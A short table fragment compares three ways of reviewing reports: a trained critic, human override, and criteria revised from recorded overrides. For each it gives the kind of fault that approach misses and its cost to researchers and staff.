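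| A critic trained on verdicts | Nobody has stated some patterns in the reviewer's decisions | Nobody can read the standard, and staff can only test it with altered reports |
| Human override | The criteria omit a fault that nobody foresaw | Researchers learn the ground for rejection only afterwards |
| New criteria from recorded overrides | The criteria omit a fault that keeps recurring | Very little, though the rules change from one version to the next |
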